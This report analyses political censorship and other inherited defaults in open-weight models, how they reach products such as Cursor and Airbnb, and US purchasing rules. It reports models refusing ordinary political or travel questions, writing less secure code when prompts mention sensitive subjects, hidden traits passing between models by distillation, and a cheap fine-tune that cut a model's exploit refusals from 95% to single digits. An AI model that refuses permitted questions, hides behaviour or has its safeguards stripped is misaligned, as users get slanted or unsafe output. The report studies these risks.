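The effect depended on the teacher and student having the same base model or very closely related ones. The researchers gave a mathematical argument for why this might be. If two models start from the same weights, a small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. If the starting weights differ, there is no reason to expect the same step to move the student in that direction.

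Subliminal learning probably cannot explain what the Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs inherited, because R1 does not share a base model with them. Subliminal learning is a bigger concern when a company distils one Qwen derivative into another, because the company could read every line of the training data and still miss a trait. The experiments tested simpler preferences and general misbehaviour, so it is unclear whether political censorship can pass between models this way.

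### When compression undoes a correction

Perplexity's R1 1776 shows that outsiders can remove much of a model's censorship if they try. Its training set contained about 40,000 prompts in several languages, according to Naseh and colleagues. They ran their own 10,030 prompts through Perplexity's service and found no censored answers.

An uncensored answer can still be wrong. R1 1776 described the activist Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests, which he was not. The researchers also got the original R1 to answer the questions it had censored. When they used GPT-4.1 to compare the accuracy of the two models' answers, it chose R1's 58% of the time. A language model is a poor substitute for a fact-checker, but the result is a reason to check accuracy separately from refusals.

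Perplexity also made a smaller version of R1 1776 from DeepSeek's 70-billion-weight distilled model. Rager and colleagues tested it at two levels of numerical precision, so the changes to this one set of weights are unusually well documented.

| Version | What the developer had done | Response to sensitive Chinese topics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta's original model | Answered |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | DeepSeek trained it on R1's outputs | Refused |
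| R1 1776 70B at 16 bits | Perplexity retrained it to answer | Answered |
| R1 1776 70B at 8 bits | The same model, compressed | Refused 10 groups of topics |

When the researchers asked about Tiananmen Square, the 16-bit version described the protests and the crackdown. The compressed 8-bit version gave a stock apology like those from DeepSeek's models. Perplexity had tested the 16-bit version during development, but an engineer there confirmed that its public service was running the 8-bit version. The company had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

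Rager and colleagues do not establish why compression brought the refusals back. One plausible explanation is that fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, and rounding can erase small changes. Suppose the compressed format can store 0.41 and 0.42 but nothing in between. If Perplexity's training raised a weight from 0.411 to 0.414, both values round to 0.41 and the change is lost. This would not happen to every weight, but losing enough of these changes might restore the old behaviour while leaving general ability almost intact.

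This single case doesn't show that compression always restores censorship. In another model, it might have no effect on refusals, or weaken ones that the deployer wanted to keep. But it shows why test results for one version can't be assumed to hold for another. A supplier may have an excellent report on the full-precision model, while the customer receives an 8-bit copy that nobody has tested. A test of maths or general knowledge is unlikely to reveal the problem, but repeating the political questions on the final copy could, and it costs very little compared with training a model.

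A fixed list of questions can also miss refusals that nobody expected. Rager and colleagues tested their search program on Tulu 3, whose developers had published the data they used to teach it what to refuse. The program found 83% of the topics the model was taught to refuse, only slightly more than the 77% found by asking the model for a list. The difference was larger with DeepSeek's model, because the program revealed the sensitive Chinese topics and asking the model directly did not.

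Outsiders can also examine a model's internal activity. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a trusted model to imitate the internal activity of a suspect one on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. When they applied this method to Qwen2.5 and ranked 518 groups of prompts, the two groups most relevant to Chinese censorship ranked much higher than chance would predict. The method shows where the models differ internally, but someone still has to read the answers to find out whether the difference matters.

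### The tokenizer that comes with the model

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A common English word is often a single token, but a word in a language the tokenizer's designers had little text for may break into many. The developer fixes the tokenizer's vocabulary before pretraining, and the model then learns a set of numbers to represent each token. Replacing the vocabulary means retraining the part of the model that takes in tokens, so people who adapt a model usually keep the original.

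In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) compared how many tokens the same text needs in different languages, using 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages and seven tokenizers from 2023 and 2024. With o200k, which OpenAI released in 2024, the Amharic text needed 6.8 times as many tokens as the English, and the Yorùbá text 3.1 times as many. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use an extended version of o200k.

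Suppose a charity wants a model to read 10,000 health leaflets, each 1,000 tokens long in English, and a hosting company charges $2 per million tokens. The English leaflets contain 10 million tokens and would cost $20 to process. At Câmara's ratios, the Yorùbá versions would cost $62 and the Amharic ones $136. If the charity ran the model on its own computers, the extra tokens would take more time and electricity to process. A model that can take in 128,000 tokens at once could fit 128 of the leaflets in English but only 18 in Amharic.

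The exact ratios depend on the text. Câmara cites another study that used programming lessons and found a ratio of about 2.4 for Yorùbá with the same tokenizer. He founded a company that is developing a competing kind of model, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. That matters less here because anyone can repeat the count using the public tokenizers and the Declaration.

The languages a tokenizer is designed for can make a large difference to how well it handles text. The Brazilian model Tucano, whose vocabulary was built from Portuguese, needed about 24% fewer tokens for Guarani and Quechua than the best global tokenizer. But it could not represent up to half of the text in some non-Latin scripts. Developers can also add tokens to an existing vocabulary, but they then have to train the model to use them. Câmara says other researchers have proposed this approach for 12 less common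 languages.

Câmara argues that fine-tuning is also a poor way to add knowledge. He cites earlier research in which models learned new facts slowly during fine-tuning and produced more false statements as they learned them. A ministry that fine-tunes a foreign model on its own documents may get the right tone and format, but it shouldn't assume that the model can now answer questions about the country accurately.

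### Answers that change by accident

Fine-tuning can also change defaults that the person doing it never considered. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 200 questions and answers about economics. They wrote one set of answers that favoured free markets and low spending, and another that leaned left. Both were dry, factually defensible and mild enough to pass moderation checks.

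Training on right-leaning answers moved the model to the right on subjects that the data never mentioned, including criminal justice and the environment, and training on left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Its answers on everyday matters such as holidays and food also changed, but less. On open questions about social groups, the model trained on right-leaning answers gave extreme answers 28% of the time, while the original gave none. The right-leaning model's score on a maths test stayed within one percentage point of the original's, so a company that tested only for lost ability would have missed these changes.

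Graham and colleagues also trained the model on material closer to what a business might choose. Training on 62 practical questions about business and finance shifted its politics in the same directions, though less strongly. Even economics answers they had written to be balanced moved the model to the right. Because GPT-4.1 started with a leftward lean, training it on balanced material could unintentionally change its politics.

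The researchers ran their main experiments on a closed model, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, but they found the same effect in Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. The effect also persisted when they mixed in general training data. Still, this is a workshop paper, and the researchers trained for several passes on small, uniform datasets. A company using thousands of varied customer-service conversations might see a much smaller shift.

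The direction of these changes can be hard to predict. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to prefer teams from the American South and another to prefer teams from coastal states, using fewer than 100 examples for each. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal, but both moved away from the original model in similar ways, with no clear partisan direction. Both also became less coherent. When asked to explain its rating of abortion, one started talking about taco ingredients. Some of the change may therefore have been damage to the models rather than a shift in their political views.

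*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) examines similar spillover between political topics in open Llama and Qwen models, and tests a fine-tuning method intended to limit it. Until such methods are common, it is safer to repeat political tests after any fine-tuning, including when a bank trains a model on accounts and cards.

### Cheap changes and missing comparisons

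Many defaults persist mainly because nobody tries to change them. Perplexity removed most of R1's political refusals with a set of prompts that a medium-sized company could afford to assemble, and Naseh and colleagues added new ones with 30 examples. Political lean is also easy to shift, but shifting it by a chosen amount on a chosen subject is harder because the change tends to spread. A model's tokenizer and gaps in knowledge are much harder to fix because both require training on a larger scale.

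Corrections that take little training may also be easy to lose. If a few dozen examples can change whether a model refuses a request, someone who fine-tunes the model later can undo the correction without noticing, and compression can apparently undo it too. A company that buys a corrected model therefore needs to know whether it was fine-tuned or compressed after the correction.

The most useful comparison would put the same questions to every version of a model, from the base model to the compressed copy inside a product. Lin recommends comparing versions with and without fine-tuning while keeping any outside filters the same, so that the filters can't explain the difference. Rager and colleagues came close to such a comparison with the Llama line, but they measured only refusals. Similar work on Qwen would be especially useful if it asked base and instruct versions about Chinese politics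 in several languages and counted omissions as well as refusals.

There is also little evidence about the 4-bit copies that people run on laptops, or about the commercial derivatives that most customers use. Evidence about code is scarce too, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of CrowdStrike's Tibet test on R1 1776. Running it would show whether Perplexity's retraining also made the model's code safer when a prompt contains political words, or only taught it to talk about Tibet.

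## How do these models reach products without buyers knowing?

A product usually carries only the name of the company that sells it, and the model inside may have passed through several other companies first. A buyer may therefore not know that a customer-service assistant runs on Qwen, or think to check how it answers questions about Taiwan.

Suppose a bank buys an assistant that a software firm built on an open-weight model. The model's developer uploads the weights to a public repository such as Hugging Face, on a page that gives the model's name, maker and licence. The software firm can often download them without a contract or payment, so neither company has a sales record naming the other. The firm then fine-tunes the model on banking conversations and saves the result under a new name. The weights are numbers, with no label identifying who trained them. If the firm publishes its version,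 it can list the original as the "base model", but Hugging Face relies largely on uploaders to fill that in. If the firm keeps its version private, no public page shows which model it came from.

The firm may also rent computers from a cloud host. The bank's app sends each question to the host and receives text back, along with whatever model name the firm has chosen. The bank's contract names the software firm and the customer sees only the bank's logo, so the model's origin can be lost without anyone lying. If the software firm started from someone else's derivative, it may not know the original developer either.

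Outsiders can sometimes tell which model a product is built on, because a derivative usually keeps the original model's tokenizer and may keep some of its response patterns. But this takes expertise, and someone has to be suspicious enough to check. Asking the assistant what it is isn't reliable, because the seller can use a system prompt to make it answer with the product's name.

### The House investigation

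Much of the public detail about Chinese models in American products comes from *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report that the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party released on 20 November 2026. The committees began in April by writing to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding program Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. They requested documents, reviewed the companies' written answers and internal evaluation records, and received briefings from all three. They also held classified briefings and closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics.

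The two committee chairmen, Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the report in the month their party lost its House majority (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The headline of the announcement, House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models, so the committees were not presenting the report as a neutral study. But wariness of Chinese technology is common in both parties, and Lau and colleagues describe bipartisan support for tighter controls on chip sales to China. The chairmen's party probably matters less than the purpose of one of the committees, which is to investigate the Chinese Communist Party.

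The report can't show how common the practice is, because at least two of its three companies had already attracted attention for using Chinese models. When they opened the inquiry, the chairmen pointed to an October 2025 remark by Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Anysphere's use of a Chinese model was also already public. The committees themselves call the three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an article on a little-known news site whose staff read roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages.

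Most of the facts about each company also come from that company, which had good reason to make its use of Chinese models sound careful and easy to reverse. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that the committees did not establish that this use had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information. The chairmen still recommend barring Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work.

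### Cursor and the leftover model name

Anysphere makes Cursor, a code editor that offers AI models, including the company's own. On 19 March 2026 it announced one of them, Composer 2, in a blog post that mentioned neither the Kimi model nor its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. About two days later, a developer using the name Fynn found the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in Cursor's API settings, according to *Cursor Composer 2 Review* (2026). The first part refers to Kimi K2.5, and "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger then acknowledged that "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Customers might not have found out then if Anysphere had given the model a different internal name.

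Kimi's licence could have revealed the origin earlier, because it requires prominent attribution from any product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Cursor's revenue was about $2 billion a year, or roughly $167 million a month. The missing credit does not by itself prove a breach, since a company can negotiate different terms with a developer. But it does show that buyers can infer little from a missing credit about whether a product is built on another developer's model.

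Anysphere stressed how much it had changed the model. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Anysphere's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that Anysphere specialized the general-purpose model for coding through further pretraining, then reinforcement learning. The finished model has about 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them at a time.

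That is a great deal of further training, but Moonshot's and Anysphere's shares of the computing power don't show how much each company shaped the model's behaviour. Even a little training can change what a model refuses, as Naseh and colleagues showed with Qwen. Anysphere's much larger effort concentrated on code, so it could have greatly changed how Composer 2 fixes bugs while leaving its answers about Tibet mostly unchanged from Moonshot's model. It could also have changed those answers by accident, as Graham and colleagues found when they trained a model on economics.

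A political default would rarely matter when Composer 2 is fixing a payment form, but it could when the model writes text that people will read, such as sample articles for a news site, questions for a history quiz or the list of countries in a delivery form. Even then, the source of an answer could be hard to identify. If the model listed Taiwan as a province of China, it might have learned that from Moonshot's training or from the international standard for country codes, which uses similar wording.

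Less secure code would be a more serious problem and harder to notice. In their April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee cited CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more vulnerable code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. CrowdStrike tested a different company's model, so its finding is a reason to test Composer 2 in the same way but isn't evidence that Composer 2 has the flaw. Anyone with a Cursor subscription could do this by requesting the same program many times and changing only the customer named in the prompt. They couldn't tell from the results alone whether any difference came from Kimi or from Anysphere's training, but that matters less to a customer than whether the code is safe.

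Anysphere told the committees it would "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, Mint reported, citing CNBC. The motive may also be commercial. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 and has a business reason to replace Kimi with its own Grok models, which Cursor has helped train.

### Airbnb's support assistant

Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the US. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb told investigators it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none. It also said closed models offered "limited flexibility", whereas it could fully adapt open-weight ones.

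Chesky had talked publicly about Airbnb's use of Qwen months before the committees wrote to him, whereas Cursor's launch post left out Kimi. But a guest who asks Airbnb's assistant for a refund has probably never read an interview with Chesky, so a company's public statement doesn't necessarily inform the people who use its product.

The committees accept that running Qwen in the US greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. In Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the China technology specialist Samm Sacks argues more broadly that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, not who made the model. She is right about where the data goes, but moving the weights to another country doesn't change what the model refuses or leaves out. The copy on Airbnb's US server would give the same answer about Taiwan as an identical copy in Hangzhou.

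Airbnb's business is travel, so some of its assistant's conversations will involve Taipei, Lhasa or Hong Kong, though most conversations about refunds and door codes have nothing to do with Chinese politics. A guest might ask whether a visa for China covers Taiwan, or whether it is safe to visit during a protest. DeepSeek's refusal to give advice on part of the Great Wall shows that a political restriction can affect ordinary travel questions, though DeepSeek is a different model from Qwen and Airbnb has fine-tuned its versions. If only one in 10,000 exchanges touched on a sensitive subject, the assistant would handle eight of them a day, or about 2,900 a year.

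The summaries deserve at least as much attention as the assistant, because a guest can see when the assistant refuses a question and ask for a person, but a summary can leave something out without anyone noticing. For example, a guest might complain that a host turned her away after learning that she was Uyghur. If the summary records only that the host cancelled, a support worker who relies on it could treat a discrimination complaint as a routine refund. Chinese models sometimes leave out sensitive details, as Qiu and colleagues found with R1, but the researchers asked it to comment on political topics. Omissions may be less likely when a model summarises a call, because the detail is already in the text it receives.

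Language ability is probably the default that affects Airbnb's customers most often. Its hosts and guests write in many languages, and a model could summarize a complaint in Swahili less accurately than one in English or Chinese. The cause need not be political, and an American model could have the same weakness.

### DoorDash's 25 model families

Bot Mutiny reports that DoorDash told the committees its engineers had tested or downloaded models from at least six Chinese companies. DoorDash had authorised 25 Chinese model families and put them to "non-trivial" use, meaning it spent at least $5,000 on computing and running costs for each. That is a low threshold for a company of DoorDash's size, since all 25 families could have met it with combined costs of $125,000. The count therefore shows how readily the company's engineers turn to Chinese models, but not how much of its business depends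 on them.

DoorDash's account is also the vaguest about what the models do. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies' uses include customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, but does not match each use to a company. A political default is much more likely to appear in some of these tasks than in others. A model that counts milk cartons in a photograph is very unlikely to generate a view on Taiwan. One that sorts restaurants by cuisine might have to classify Taiwanese food as Chinese or list it separately, and one that answers customers could be asked about anything.

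The company told the committees that it checks each model file against a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and allows only secure file formats, which should stop a downloaded file from running hidden programs. It said it also treats the models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and uses several overlapping guardrails. These are sensible defences against tampering and harmful actions by a model. But the hash would still match if the developer itself had trained the model to avoid a subject. Checks on outputs could catch a dangerous command or an abusive reply, but they would probably miss a polite answer that leaves out an important fact.

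DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model, which it had built into a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. The ease of most of these switches weakens the chairmen's comparison with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese firms whose equipment US carriers installed despite a 2012 warning from Congress. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. A company that can quickly change models is in a much better position than a rural phone company that has to replace the radios on its towers. The chairmen make a stronger point when they say that derivatives are harder to trace than equipment. A carrier can inspect a tower to see who made the radio, but Cursor's customers could not inspect Composer 2 in this way.

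### How many people use Chinese models?

Companies choose Chinese models for understandable reasons. In *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models* (Uren, 2026), published by the national-security site Lawfare, all three companies say they select models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and that Chinese open-weight models compete well on each. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when bought through an API. Bot Mutiny adds that six Chinese models ranked above the best American open-weight model in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed.

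According to the committees, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository, presumably Hugging Face, in the year before the report. This figure comes from Bot Mutiny. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* also concludes that Chinese open-weight models seem to have caught up with or even overtaken other countries' models in adoption.

Downloads are a poor measure of use, though. Automated systems may fetch the same files every time they start a new server, so one company can account for thousands of downloads. A student who tries a model once and deletes it counts as much as a business that puts it into a product. Downloads can also understate use, since Airbnb could in principle download Qwen once, copy it to as many machines as it needs and use it for 29 million exchanges a year. The 41% also covers the whole repository, so it is not an estimate of American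 use.

Figures from OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to different companies' models, come closer to measuring activity. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens that its American users requested went to open-weight models, and most of those models were Chinese. Chinese models therefore handled between 30% and 60% of OpenRouter's American traffic. Their share of all American AI use is likely to be lower, because OpenRouter's users have chosen a service that makes it easy to compare prices and switch models. Its figures also leave out people who use ChatGPT and firms that buy directly from Anthropic.

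OpenRouter's data also leaves out use by companies that run models on their own machines, which is why the committees warn that data from such services could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. Airbnb's exchanges, for example, would not appear in it. Nobody can say confidently whether this missing private use is larger or smaller than the missing use of closed American models.

Spending is even less informative. Suppose a company sends half its tokens to an American model and half to a Chinese one that costs a thirtieth as much. The Chinese model accounts for only about 3% of the spending. If the company then moves that model to its own servers, it stops paying for access, and the cost of running the model becomes part of its general computing bill.

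Counting the Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face would show how often people adapt the model, not how many people it reaches. The total would include quantised copies that differ only in size and experiments that nobody uses. It would leave out versions that companies keep private, as Airbnb presumably does, and any derivative whose uploader didn't name Qwen as its base. A model with 1,000 derivatives could reach fewer people than one with a single derivative inside a popular app.

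None of these measures shows how many people receive a model's defaults. To estimate that number, researchers would need to know which products contain which models and how many people use each product. The committees propose an AI bill of materials, which would supply the first piece of information.

### Which of the risks concern defaults?

Uren agrees with the report's main conclusion that the US needs better open-weight models of its own, but calls its account of the specific risks to companies "a bit handwavy". The committees warn that Chinese models are becoming riskier as they become more capable, and that ordinary security evaluations might miss the problems. He replies that any AI system could have faults that are hard to detect, so companies should take precautions wherever a model was made. In his view, DoorDash's safeguards suggest that at least some already do.

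His criticism is fair when applied to hidden security flaws. A warning that tests may miss flaws doesn't help a company choose between Qwen and Llama unless there is some reason to think Qwen has more of them. The evidence on political restrictions is more specific and doesn't depend on assuming an undetectable flaw. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models refused far more political requests about China than otherwise identical requests about a foreign democracy. But the researchers tested models as their developers supplied them, while Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash use models for other tasks, in some cases after extensive retraining.

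Several of the report's more alarming examples concern a separate danger, that criminals will download powerful weights. Testers found that the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyber exploits without human help. An estimated $4,400 was enough to cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. The chairmen also describe attacks on South Korean banks in which the intruder used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The worry is justified, but it has little bearing on what happens to an Airbnb guest, because a criminal can download the same files whether or not Airbnb uses Qwen.

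The committees also examined military records, including a tender for a Chinese army cyber training facility that required DeepSeek. They point out that large American companies also use some of the model families in these records. Anyone can use an open-weight model, so it isn't surprising that two very different organisations chose the same one. Their choice shows that the model is useful, but not how either organisation's copy behaves.

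Uren, IANS and Smalley mention no test of the companies' own copies of the models for political defaults. Airbnb could run one fairly cheaply by borrowing Liu and colleagues' method. It could take a few hundred realistic complaints, make versions that differ only in the country or ethnic group mentioned, and put them through the summariser it uses. If the summaries left out a Uyghur guest's complaint of discrimination more often than an identical one from a Kurdish guest, Airbnb would have found a default that matters in its own product. The test should include the languages its customers write in, since Noels and colleagues found that Qwen refused most often in Arabic. An American company that builds its support assistant on Llama could usefully run the same test.

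## Can government purchasing rules keep unwanted defaults out?

A government buying a chatbot can exclude underlying models by origin, for instance by refusing anything DeepSeek made, or it can require a behaviour, such as factual answers, from any developer's model. An origin rule is simpler to apply, because officials only need to know where a model came from, but it removes an unwanted default only if an excluded developer was responsible for it. A behaviour rule addresses the default directly, but someone has to define the behaviour and test for it. The US now uses both approaches in federal purchasing.

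### The order against DeepSeek

Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, signed Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 on 24 July 2026. It took effect for federal civilian agencies that month, but the department did not make it public until 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. Its legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government keep information technology out of federal systems on security grounds.

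Agencies must keep DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products off approved-product lists and online marketplaces, as IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) describes. They must also remove those products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase Wiley lawyers quote in Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). A Reuters report in Business Standard, *US bans Chinese AI DeepSeek from civilian government agency IT systems* (2026), describes the purchasing ban as covering third-party products too. Whether it does should matter little in practice, because an agency would have to remove such a product as soon as it arrived.

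The phrase about third-party products seems to cover a derivative released under a new name. Perplexity's R1 1776, for example, is a fine-tuned copy of DeepSeek-R1. A civilian agency would therefore have to remove a research tool built on R1 1776, even though Naseh and colleagues found no censored answers when they tested the model. Running the weights on a US server would not exempt the tool, because the wording applies regardless of where the model runs.

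The order covers DeepSeek's own distilled models, which are small versions of Qwen and Llama, because they are DeepSeek products. It is less clear whether the order covers another firm's distilled model, such as a version of Llama that an American firm trained on answers collected from R1. The phrase "using DeepSeek implementations" might include using R1 to develop another model, or it might cover only software that contains DeepSeek's weights. On the broader reading, an agency would have to remove the American firm's model even if that model had picked up none of R1's censorship.

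The order does not cover models from other Chinese developers. An agency could comply by switching from R1 to an Alibaba model, although Alibaba's Qwen3 Max did no better than R1 on Ko's questions about Taiwan. The order therefore excludes a model whose developer removed most of the censorship but allows others that still have it.

Most of the department's reasons, however, concern data rather than political defaults: DeepSeek's servers are in China, its accounts collect personal information, and Chinese authorities could gain access to whatever federal staff type. These reasons apply to DeepSeek's app and hosted service, not to a copy of the weights on an agency's own machine. The department also said that the models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the research it cited found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. NIST's finding that agents running on R1-0528 were easy to hijack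 would have been better evidence for excluding the weights. MeriTalk also reports the warning most relevant to defaults, that DeepSeek's models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content.

A total ban is still easier to administer, because an agency doesn't have to work out whether a supplier's retraining removed every problem, or repeat the tests whenever the supplier compresses the model. But a ban also excludes derivatives that would have passed the tests.

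### How contractors are supposed to find out

The order affects some private companies, but only in their federal work. According to Legal 500, contractors whose civilian contracts include the standard supply-chain clause must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek-based products or used them on the contract. They must report anything they find within three business days. An engineering firm that used a DeepSeek-based coding assistant on a federal project would have to report it, but could keep using the assistant for other clients. The regulations behind the act, published on eCFR, do not otherwise require non-federal organisations to remove anything.

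A reasonable inquiry may find nothing if the software supplier doesn't know its model's origin. The contractor would probably ask the supplier, receive an honest "no" and pass it on. The order's wording covers hidden derivatives, but many suppliers don't keep the records needed to enforce it, which is one reason the House chairmen want an AI bill of materials.

Agencies can ask the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for an exception if, for example, a product is critical to their mission. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that requests were due within 60 days of the order. That deadline fell on 22 September, almost four weeks before the order became public, so a supplier who first learned of it in October was too late to ask its agency customer to apply. The secretary must review the order every year, which gives the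 department a chance to reconsider derivatives such as R1 1776.

### Defence rules and proposed laws

The Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and the Director of National Intelligence have issued separate DeepSeek orders for their own systems. These two orders and the civilian one define the banned products differently. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that civilian agencies face broader restrictions, including one on products developed using DeepSeek implementations. A tool built on R1 1776 could therefore be banned at the Department of Education but not by the Pentagon's order. Congress has also directed the Pentagon, in Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, to exclude AI developed by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns it.

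An older provision could eventually cover more developers. Section 805 of the 2024 defence authorisation act bars the Pentagon from contracting with companies on its list of "Chinese military companies", or with companies they control. The ban took effect on 30 June 2026, but according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), it so far applies only to direct purchases and subcontracts. An American software firm selling a renamed derivative is not on the list, so its product is unaffected. From 30 June 2027, the ban will extend to "goods or services that include goods or services produced or developed by" listed companies. If Alibaba is on the list then, a chatbot containing Qwen could fall under the ban wherever it runs, although a supplier might argue that Congress did not mean "goods" to include free weights. A model merely trained on Qwen's outputs would be easier to defend, because it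 need not include anything Alibaba made.

Some bills have narrower definitions. A Senate bill on DeepSeek, reproduced in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, would cover "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from High-Flyer or a company it owns. This wording describes an app or online service, so it does not clearly cover R1's weights inside an American company's product, and it would be very hard to apply to a distilled model.

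The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would require a federal council to list AI made by foreign adversaries and would bar agencies from using it, with some exceptions. The council could add AI from new developers without another act of Congress. But a firm could fine-tune a listed model and rename it, so officials would still need to trace where products came from. The bill expires in January 2027 if the current Congress doesn't pass it.

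The broadest proposal, from the House chairmen whose investigation covered Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash, would prohibit all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work, Yeni Şafak reports. Congress has not enacted it. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), which opened the inquiry, describes its subject as AI models "developed by Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax", including open-weight ones. That wording would clearly cover a copy of Qwen on an American server, but perhaps not Composer 2, because Moonshot developed the base and Anysphere, an American company, did most of the training. A law would need to specify whether "developed" refers to the original weights, the latest training or any earlier model in the lineage.

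| Rule | Legal status in late November 2026 | Renamed derivative | Rival's model trained on its outputs | Original weights on a US server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security's DeepSeek order | In force for civilian agencies | Covered | Unclear | Covered |
| Section 805, listed companies | In force for direct purchases | Possibly from June 2027 | Doubtful | Possibly from June 2027 |
| Senate DeepSeek bill | Proposed | Probably not | No | Doubtful if another company runs them |
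| House chairmen's ban | Proposed | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition | Covered |

None of the four rules would apply to a model that picked up Chinese restrictions from ordinary web text, as American models may have done. Any that cover derivatives would treat an untouched copy the same as a carefully corrected one.

### Banning an app is different from banning weights

Most early restrictions applied to DeepSeek's app. In February 2025, South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked access to DeepSeek on their computers because they worried about data collection and leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Italy's data-protection authority had acted against the app about a week earlier, also over personal data.

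American agencies began the same way. The Pentagon's network agency started blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department barred it from government devices (NDTV Profit, *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*). The Commerce Department told employees not to download, view or access DeepSeek's apps or websites on government equipment (TechnoMag, *US Bans China's DeepSeek on Government Devices*). Lawyers compared the concerns about DeepSeek with those behind the federal purchasing ban on Huawei equipment (Inside Government Contracts, *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*, 2025).

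These bans made sense as data protection, because an app that sends text to China is a risk however it answers questions about Taiwan. They also kept officials away from the most censored version of the model, since DeepSeek's own service adds filters to the restrictions in the weights. But an official who couldn't open DeepSeek's website could still use an American product built on R1 and get the restrictions in the weights. A ministry worried about slanted answers therefore also has to find out which models its other products use.

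### From "unbiased AI" to reasonable efforts

The American rules on model behaviour came out of domestic politics. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", and it cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological bias. In December, the budget office issued instructions in memorandum M-26-04 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies.

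The memorandum is milder than the order's title suggests. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains that the memorandum requires vendors to give agencies information about how a model was built, trained and modified, but doesn't prohibit any particular model. It also exempts national security systems, models that contractors use incidentally, and models that an agency acquires under a free, open-source licence. Alibaba has released many Qwen models under such licences, so an agency that downloads one directly would not have to collect the information it would demand from a company selling a chatbot.

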